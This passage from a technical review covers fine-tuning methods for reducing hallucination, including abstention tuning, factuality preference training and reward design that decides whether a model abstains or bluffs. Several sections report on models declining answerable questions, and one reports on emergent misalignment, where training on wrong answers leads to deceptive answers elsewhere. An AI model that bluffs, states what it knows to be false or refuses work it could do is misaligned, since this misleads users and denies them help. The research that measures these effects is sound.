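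Limiting how far the parameters could move helped much less than self-distillation. The associative memory suggests that this is because a limit on update size applies equally to every change, whether or not it disturbs an old fact, while self-distillation acts directly on the answer scores. In a test with 10,000 city-like names, a penalty on just the 76 tokens that the frozen copy considered most likely cut the loss from about 10 points to 3, while a penalty on 76 random tokens made no difference. The benefit seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

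The researchers also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. They measured helpfulness by how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, and tested memory with facts the model had known before training.

| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred, after four epochs | Known facts correct, after five epochs |
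|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The differences in helpfulness are small for a test of 200 instructions, on which the untrained model's score varied by 2 points between runs. The memory test had only 229 facts. Under standard SFT, accuracy on known facts rose to 86.9% after three epochs, then dropped to 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping after the third epoch would have preserved these facts about as well as either remedy, but a developer who watched only helpfulness would have continued, because helpfulness peaked after the fourth.

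### Where a habit of guessing still fits

Kaplan and colleagues count only lost answers as hallucinations, so their experiments provide little evidence about questions whose answers the model never knew, which the habit explanation is mainly about. For those questions, the best evidence is still the experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which changing only the labels on unfamiliar training questions changed how the model responded to new unfamiliar ones. Damage to stored facts cannot explain that change, since the model had no answers to lose.

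Both effects could come from the same process. In the associative memory, training on one question pushes the model towards the same response on similar questions. If the model has a strong stored answer, that answer usually survives, and when it doesn't, the result is interference. If the model has no stored answer, the right answer starts with no advantage, so even a small push can decide the response. The model would then copy whatever it learned to say about unfamiliar training questions, whether that was a confident guess or "I don't know".

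Even so, fixing damaged memory may not stop a model from guessing. Self-distillation ties the model to a frozen copy that has just been trained to answer every question it was given, so it probably preserves the copy's tendency to guess along with its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether their models could decline to answer.

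## Is it enough to train on what the model already knows?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can teach it to guess and can disturb the facts it has stored. Developers could avoid both problems by fine-tuning only on what the model already knows. They would lose little if fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to use its existing knowledge.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small training set should be enough. In *LIMA*, a base model became a strong assistant after fine-tuning on just 1,000 varied prompts with answers in one consistent style.

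As a general claim, the hypothesis has not held up well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, and that suitable training helped models use new knowledge to answer questions that combine several facts. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates shallow changes, roughly those of wording and style, from alignment's other effects. With only the shallow changes, a base model became safe and non-toxic but still did worse than the fully aligned model on math problems and TruthfulQA.

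Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score

The program can contain training examples, small add-on weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that work. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which covered math, translation and following instructions. But a model that had only been pre-trained typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the best scores. Post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude, so it makes abilities much easier to use even if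 pre-training supplied them.

The hypothesis gives developers a reason to think new facts are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that leaving them out reduces hallucination. The answers in LIMA's training data came mainly from online forums and human writers, and some probably contained facts the model didn't know. To test whether leaving out new facts reduces hallucination, researchers have to keep the requests the same and change the answers.

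### Letting the model write its own training answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B either on biographies the model had written itself or on ones it had written with the help of a search system. The search system raised the share of correct claims in the training biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%, as measured by FActScore. The table shows the results for biographies of 183 other people.

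| Training | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on search-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, the model's more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, search-assisted biographies over the model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

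Models trained on the more accurate text were less accurate, by a little with SFT and by a lot with DPO. In the last row, search-assisted text was always the preferred answer, so the model could tell the two answers in each pair apart by imitating the style of that text, without learning which claims are true. This model made 11 more wrong claims per biography than the model trained with SFT on the same kind of text.

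A general assistant also has to handle requests where facts hardly matter, and human answers are useful examples for those. Lin and colleagues therefore used a mixed procedure for Llama 2 70B:

1. A fine-tuned version of the model sorts 3,200 instructions by whether they call for facts. A brief history of coffee does, but a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.
2. For each factual instruction, the base model sees five similar instructions with human answers, then writes ten answers of its own. These replace the human answer in SFT. The other instructions keep their human answers.
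3. The resulting model writes several answers to each instruction for DPO. One set of pairs favors the more helpful answer. For factual instructions, a second set favors the answer with the largest share of claims that retrieved text supports.

SFT with these answers cut wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while correct claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. A judge model preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so the new model was no less helpful. On FAVA, a more varied set of factual requests, SFT made no real difference (54.2% of claims correct, against 54.4%). With DPO added, the full method scored 58.9% on FAVA, against 52.9% for standard training, and 47.9% on biographies, against 42.3%. But wrong claims per biography rose to 28.5, because the pairs that favored helpfulness also encouraged longer answers.

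Another weakness of the SFT stage is that nobody checks the model's own answers. In the biography experiment, most of the untrained model's claims were wrong. Training on such text adds no outside facts, but it gives the model practice at stating guesses.

### Choosing among the model's own answers

Preference training can teach a model to favor its better answers over its worse ones. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people, which gives up to 45 pairs to compare per person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and one of the researchers' two methods for scoring the claims was to check them against Wikipedia.

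The second used no outside source of facts. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a base model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. DPO then trained the model to prefer whichever biography had the higher average score. The researchers did the same with answers to medical questions. The table gives claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

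| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical, correct | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Scoring claims by consistency removed errors from biographies about as well as scoring them against Wikipedia did, though it added no correct claims. It comes close to training on known items, because a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. But a wrong answer that the model gives consistently scores just as high. The score also ignores whether the claim matches the model's usual answer. If a biography puts Yo-Yo Ma's birth in 1951 but the model answers "1955" in 18 of 20 attempts, the claim still scores 0.9. The older Llama 1 made slightly more wrong medical claims when trained on consistency scores than with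 SFT (6.9 against 6.3), but also more correct ones.

Later methods address other weaknesses. When DPO ranks whole answers, the preferred one can still contain false sentences, so *Mask-DPO* (2025) applies the training signal sentence by sentence. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses factuality labels to correct pairs that rank a non-factual answer above a factual one. Length is harder to control. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model's more accurate samples tended to be shorter because they left out false statements, and that DPO taught the model to write much shorter answers.

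### Does it matter who wrote the answer?

A model's own answers differ from human ones in wording and in the facts they contain. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates the two by varying the source of the training text and how the researchers chose claims from it. One filter was a probe that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They kept the number of claims in each training answer equal across the main conditions. The table gives the share of correct claims in biographies of new people.

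| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims the probe accepts | 66.9% | 42.6% | none accepted |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Training Mistral on its own text made no difference until the researchers filtered the claims. Filtering with the probe helped with both sources, so the choice of facts seems to matter at least as much as the wording. Mistral's gain over plain Wikipedia text doesn't come from making fewer claims or declining more requests, because both versions made about ten claims per biography and declined between 27% and 29% of requests. The researchers trained the probe on claims about 250 other people that they had checked against Wikipedia,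 so it did rely on some outside information.

Becker and colleagues reached a similar result with a newer model. Training the model on its own answers, as FLAME did, made it no more factual than standard SFT. The largest gains came from training on answers rewritten to contain only claims the base model could recall consistently. This training also made the model better at refusing unanswerable questions, but the model gave fewer facts and declined more questions it should have answered.

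Training can also preserve the model's wording without staying within its knowledge. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) show one copy of a model both the question and an expert's answer. A second copy sees only the question and learns to match the first copy's probabilities for each token of the expert's answer, which avoids suppressing other reasonable wordings. On Qwen and Llama models, this gave higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and generally did less harm to other abilities, much as self-distillation protected old facts in Kaplan's experiments. But if the expert's answer places Benedict in Hubbard County, the first copy can take that fact from the prompt. The second copy has to produce a fact it may not have, which is the same mismatch that teaches a model to guess.

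### The costs of using only known items

Once a model has learned the required format, training on items it already knows produces almost no gradient. It also prepares the model less well for uncertain questions than training on MaybeKnown facts does.

Known items also can't teach a model when to admit ignorance, because answering them is always the right response. The models in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* learned to decline only because the researchers inserted an apology wherever no claim about a subject passed the filter. Training only on known items could also weaken a model's existing tendency to decline, as HighlyKnown facts apparently did in Pletenev's experiment.

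Training on known items may also make a model overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on science questions and varied the share it already knew. Calibration got worse as this share rose. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. Removing known questions does not reliably fix this, though. When the researchers removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one benchmark and got worse on another.

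### False answers to questions the model knows

Training on a wrong answer does a different kind of harm when the model knows the right one, because it pushes the model to dishonestly assert something it has grounds to reject. On questions the model fails, it may have nothing that contradicts the wrong answer.

Pass rates can hide this problem, because an item the model knows looks like one it fails if the reference answer is wrong. Keeping only items with high pass rates would remove such items, but a developer who seeks out failed items would train on them.

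Contradicting what a model knows can also damage its memory. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by teaching models 2,000 facts and then training them on 1,000 more. In some runs the later facts were new, such as the mother tongue of an invented person, and in others they contradicted what the model had learned. The new facts left most of the earlier knowledge intact, but the contradictions destroyed much of it, including facts on unrelated subjects. With full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many epochs to learn the contradictions, which could have added to the damage. But the same pattern appeared with LoRA, where both kinds of fact had identical training settings. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and small, and the experiment measured memory rather than honesty.

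Training on false answers might also cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on harmful or incorrect answers in one narrow area gives harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. A mildly wrong trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about math, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The trained models gave false answers to open-ended questions but still assigned the true answers higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

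Other experiments had different results. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than training on obviously wrong advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it.

None of these three studies compares false answers to questions the model can answer correctly with false answers to questions it can't, so they cannot show which are more likely to cause misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came close in another experiment, where they trained models to deny single facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. They started with 20 facts but dropped the eight that the model did not already know, all of which concerned events after its training data ended.

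## Can failed items be used to teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Failed items can give a model the practice at declining that known items cannot, provided developers change the answers. The usual method, abstention tuning, has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set, once or several times.
2. Compare its answers with the reference answers and mark the questions it fails.
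3. Replace the answers to those questions with "I don't know", or add an expression of doubt. Keep a correct answer for the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result with ordinary SFT.

### Three ways to mark a question as failed

The early papers on this method differ most in the second step. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested the model once on each question. It kept the reference answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model is therefore still trained to state facts it doesn't know, but it also learns to mark them as unsure. Some later comparisons use the name R-Tuning for a version that replaces the answer with "I don't know".

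Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers and, in their main experiments, marked a question as failed only if all ten were wrong. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten but treated a question as known only if all ten were right. The two rules give very different results for uncertain items. The table shows the chance that each rule marks a question for refusal, assuming the sampled attempts are independent.

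| Pass rate | R-Tuning (one attempt wrong) | Yang (all ten wrong) | Cheng (any of ten wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 65% |

Cheng's rule makes a refusal the training target for most questions that a model gets right nine times in ten.

### Prudence and over-conservativeness

A model that declines everything never states a falsehood, so the share of wrong answers is a poor measure of success on its own. Yang and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after training and calculate two scores:

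prudence = questions declined after training / all questions, counting only those that the model answered correctly neither before nor after

over-conservativeness = questions declined after training / all questions, counting only those that the model answered correctly before

The honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness). Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before training. After training, it declines to answer 7 of those 70 and 15 of the other 30, and gets the remaining 15 wrong. Its over-conservativeness is 10% (7 of 70), its prudence is 50% (15 of 30), and its honesty score is 70%. A model scores 50% if it always declines or never declines.

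Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with several kinds of label. *Absolute* labels failed questions with a fixed apology and the rest with one of the model's own correct answers. *Confidence* adds a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident" to those correct answers. *Multisample* makes a separate training example from each of the ten answers sampled per question, replacing only the wrong ones with the apology. The table shows results on new TriviaQA questions.

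| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

The labels that reflect pass rate did best. With Multisample, a question that the model gets right three times in ten appears three times with the answer and seven times with the apology. A model that learns these proportions and then gives its most likely response should decline when its pass rate is below about 50%. Absolute instead teaches the model to answer every time, even on a question it gets right only three times in ten.

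Cheng's stricter rule had a much larger drawback. After SFT, Llama 2 7B Chat gave wrong answers to only 6% of TriviaQA questions, but it got just 28.6% right. It declined about 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before training, or 19.2% of all questions. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold, the model answered more questions correctly but declined fewer of those it didn't know.

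DPO recovered many of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues first ran SFT on half the data, then built preference pairs from the model's sampled answers to the other half. They ranked correct answers above refusals for known questions, and refusals above wrong answers for the rest. Correct answers rose to 39.3%, probably because these pairs penalize needless refusals directly, whereas SFT only shows the model what to say.

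### Refusals on new kinds of question

R-Tuning's training questions all had answers, yet the models also learned to decline unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises. Three small models declined 87% to 99% of the questions on three benchmarks of this kind. Models fine-tuned on the ordinary answers declined at most 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. But any model that declines often will score well on a benchmark with only unanswerable questions.

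Yang and colleagues also asked questions about papers from 2023, which the model could not have seen. The version trained to state numerical confidence declined 87% of these but only 5% of 1,000 questions that it almost certainly could answer, so its refusals depended on what it knew.

A more recent comparison is less encouraging. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, using the version of R-Tuning that replaces answers. They tested it on new questions from NaturalQuestions and on three other benchmarks, including BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each cell shows the figures before and after training, and the last column is calculated from their results.

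| Benchmark | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 38.7% → 24.8% | 55.3% → 18.4% | 6.0% → 56.8% | 41% → 57% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% → 55.4% | 27.1% → 8.7% | 1.3% → 35.9% | 73% → 86% |
| BioASQ | 55.8% → 27.9% | 43.9% → 6.5% | 0.3% → 65.6% | 56% → 81% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7% → 10.3% | 18.0% → 1.9% | 0.3% → 87.8% | 82% → 84% |

On NaturalQuestions, the model avoided about 2.7 wrong answers for every correct one it lost. That could be worthwhile for some uses, such as medical advice. On ARC-Challenge, it lost more than four correct answers for every wrong one it avoided. Its remaining answers were hardly more accurate than before, so it was declining questions almost at random. Qwen2.5 7B did better on ARC-Challenge. It declined 45% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 89% to 96%.

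### Why models decline too much

One cause is inconsistent labels on uncertain items. If a model has a pass rate of 0.1 on a question, all eight of its sampled answers will be wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Among many such questions, about 43% would get "I don't know" as their target and 57% would keep the answer, though nothing about the model's knowledge distinguishes the two groups. "I don't know" may be a sensible response at this pass rate, but training on opposite targets for questions that look alike to the model may lead it to decline others that it could have answered. Taking more samples reduces the problem. In Gao's own method, which uses reinforcement learning and estimates what the model can answer during training, eight samples led to 42.7% correct answers on NaturalQuestions, compared with 32.2% for four.

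*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal representations of questions labeled for refusal with those of questions labeled for answering, and found many pairs with nearly identical representations but opposite labels.

Labels also go stale as the model changes. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the questions it knew best, then retested it on the whole training set. On MMLU, the probability of the correct answer rose for up to 69% of the questions where it had been below 50%. On TriviaQA, the pass rate rose for only 12–23% of such questions. These figures include even tiny increases, so many fewer questions would have changed from failed to known. Stale labels therefore seem to be a weaker explanation for open questions than for multiple-choice ones.

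Labels from a different model are even worse. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made for Mistral 7B and for Baichuan2 7B. The share of all questions that Llama knew the answer to but declined to answer rose from 19.2% to 27.7% and 36.4%, respectively. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of refusals in those training sets, but the results suggest that a developer can't reuse another model's list of failed questions.

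A third possible cause is that the model learns refusal as a style. Because the refusal always has the same wording, SFT soon trains little except whether to begin one, and the model may decide that from superficial features of the question. Gao and colleagues blame memorized refusal patterns for poor results on unfamiliar tasks, but they did not test this directly. The nearly random refusals on ARC-Challenge fit their explanation. Yang's results on questions about recent papers count against it as a general explanation. So does Kang's finding that models learned when to abstain only if the "I don't know" labels matched what the models did not know.

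The proportion of refusals in the training set matters too. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share with real answers. As this share rose, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every real answer, which probably explains some of their models' caution.

Their remedy, CRaFT, first removes from the training set the failed questions on which the model improved during the trial fine-tuning. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the failed questions with the least consistent ones. On MMLU, Llama 3's wrong answers fell from 21.6% with plain labels to 9.6% with CRaFT, but its correct answers also fell, from 63.9% to 53.3%. Correct answers fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, so CRaFT mostly made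 the models more cautious, although it was meant to reduce needless refusals.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement in all eight, because their score is

correct answers − wrong answers × (correct before training / wrong before training)

Llama 3 started with about two correct MMLU answers for every wrong one, so in the score, avoiding one wrong answer offsets losing two correct ones. Declining questions at random would leave the score at zero. CRaFT's higher score is therefore evidence that it better chooses which questions to decline, but not evidence of whether it declines too many or too few.

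### Leaving uncertain items out

An and colleagues select training questions by the model's internal activity. Their method, GeoDe, has three stages:

1. Take 10,000 TriviaQA questions and train a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether it will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary between questions that the model seems to know and those it doesn't.
2. Apply the probe to the other training questions and keep only the 25% that lie farthest from the boundary.
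3. Fine-tune the model to answer those on the known side and to say "I don't know" to the others.

The distance from the boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖, where x is the vector of internal activity and the probe learned w and b. Near the boundary, the probe could barely tell known questions from failed ones. An and colleagues call this region the gray zone.

They gave each method a score that combines how well the model answers questions it got right before training with how well it declines those it got wrong. A perfect model scores 100. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B.

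| Training questions | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection (R-Tuning) | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only those with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Nearest the probe's boundary | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Middle distance | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Farthest from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Dropping every question with mixed results provides almost half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning and requires no probe. Uncertain items, such as SliCK's MaybeKnown facts, are among the most useful for improving accuracy, but they seem to do more harm than good when teaching a model to decline. A developer may therefore need different questions for each goal.

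GeoDe does not eliminate over-abstention. In a test where Llama 3 8B received passages containing the answer, it got 71.2% of questions right before training with the version of GeoDe described here and 51.5% afterward. Wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 9.2%.

Meta used a similar approach, called knowledge probing, for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Llama 3 writes a factual question about a passage from its pre-training data, then answers it several times without seeing the passage. It then checks each answer against the passage and rates how informative the answer is. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal to use as the training target. Limiting refusals to these consistent failures should keep most uncertain items out of the refusal set. Because the passages come from the model's training data, the failures often involve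 facts that it saw but did not retain or cannot recall. Meta's report does not measure how much this step alone reduced hallucination.

### Withholding answers without training refusals

Developers can also let the model answer everything and use separate software to withhold doubtful answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with abstention training in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. A method can look accurate because it answers few questions, so they adjusted the software until both approaches answered the same share, then compared error rates among the answers given.

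At a fixed answer rate, errors can fall only if the model gets more questions right or the system gets better at choosing which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the system withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. The user sees 10 errors in 60 answers, an error rate of 17%. If training had also corrected six of those errors, the rate would be 7%.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The table gives average error rates when each method answers the same share of questions as R-Tuning.

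| Method | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% |
| Original model, answers withheld by semantic entropy | 23.6% |
| Original model, answers withheld by a probe | 24.8% |
| Model trained for accuracy, answers withheld by a probe | 20.9% |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Withholding answers when semantic entropy is high, with no further training, beat R-Tuning in all nine combinations of model and question set. TAPS, the best method in the table, first uses reinforcement learning to make the model more accurate, with no reward for declining, and then fits a probe to the trained model. Developers can change how often TAPS declines to answer by moving one threshold, whereas a model trained to abstain has a largely fixed answer rate.

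R-Tuning's original experiments had found the opposite. Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared a version of R-Tuning with an ordinary fine-tuned model whose confidence was the share of ten samples that agreed on an answer. R-Tuning was usually better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The quality of the confidence measure may explain part of the disagreement. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the model's plain output probabilities to decide which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% when they used semantic entropy.

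Withholding answers has practical drawbacks. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers to every question a user asks. A probe takes much less computation to run, but it requires labeled answers for training and access to the model's internal activity. These experiments also used short factual answers, whereas withholding a whole biography would discard its correct facts along with the wrong ones.

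## When does reinforcement learning on failed items teach honesty, and when bluffing?

Abstention tuning relies on a list of failed questions that developers draw up before training. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, because it scores each answer when the model produces it. What the model learns from a failed item then depends on the rewards. It can learn to abstain if "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer, or to bluff if a false claim earns points without being checked.

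### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn p − L(1 − p) by answering, so answering beats abstaining when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 9, it needs to be at least 90% sure. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a guess scores better than an abstention if it has any chance of being right. Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The rewards in Kang's experiments follow it too.

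Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly train and test language models as if L were zero, like an exam where a blank scores no better than a mistake. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes worse calibration and more wrong answers outside the training tasks to the same kind of reward. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target t in the test instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, which is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for 90%. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule because most give no credit for "I don't know".

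*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same payoffs in training, with the confidence target written in the prompt. An earlier method drew targets at random and trained with GRPO, but the size of the penalty did little to help the model distinguish between targets. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so penalties of 1 and 9 produce the same update. The newer method varies the target on a schedule during training, and a single model learned to behave differently at different targets.

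### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how training without penalizing wrong answers affects a model's refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They tested the models on unanswerable items, including math problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Refusals fell for every model, in some cases by more than 80%. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% before the training and 8% after.

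The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the training problems to make them unsolvable. For example, one original problem concerned subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015, and the rewritten version mentioned only "some positive integers". They replaced 10% of the training problems with these unsolvable ones, and only the answer "I don't know" earned the point on them. The table compares training with and without these problems.

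| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Including a small share of unanswerable problems in the training data more than reversed the drop in refusals for the three larger models. The smallest model declined most such problems only once they made up 30% of the data. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable math problems fell from 36% to 25%.

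The factual results are harder to interpret because all the answerable test questions were math problems. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many answerable ones.

These rewards also don't teach a model to admit that a problem is too hard for it, only to notice when a question lacks information. On an answerable problem that the model can't solve, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so the reward favors neither.

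*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline problems that lack necessary information and to say what is missing. If a problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the model earns 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for pointing out that y is undefined. On answerable problems, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The table gives results on a mixed test set, in percent.

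| Training | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No unanswerable problems | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for declining answerable problems | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

The penalty prevents a lot of over-abstention. But when the model can't solve an answerable problem, the penalty makes a wrong answer score a full point higher than an honest "I don't know". The model therefore learns to guess on the answerable items it fails, while still learning to decline unanswerable ones.

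### A middle reward for "I don't know"

A reward teaches a model about its own limits only if it ranks abstaining above being wrong on answerable questions too. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained with GRPO. It also tried other rewards for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the model's chance of being right, exceeds (1 + a) / 2. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

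| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from −1 to 0 removed 20 points of wrong answers and fewer than 4 points of right ones. About 63% of the answers removed by raising it again, to 0.5, were correct. This fits the rule, since the model should now also decline questions with pass rates between 50% and 75%.

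The model trained with a reward of 0 also declined 84.5% of the questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with a reward of −1 gave wrong answers to nearly all of those questions.

Wei and colleagues tested whether labeling failed items in advance would help further. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, gave the model a full point for abstaining. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, averaged over four benchmarks, fell from 25.6 points without the labels to 23.2 with them. They attribute the drop to labels going out of date during training, as also happens in abstention tuning.

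### The abstention trap

A three-level reward can also go wrong. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question it fails, and gets six wrong answers and two abstentions. With rewards of −1 and 0, the group average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO then gives

advantage of abstaining = (0 + 0.75) / 0.43 = 1.73

advantage of a wrong answer = (−1 + 0.75) / 0.43 = −0.58

Every group like this pushes the model towards abstaining, and one right answer does not reverse that. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention still gets an advantage of 0.71, because abstaining scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

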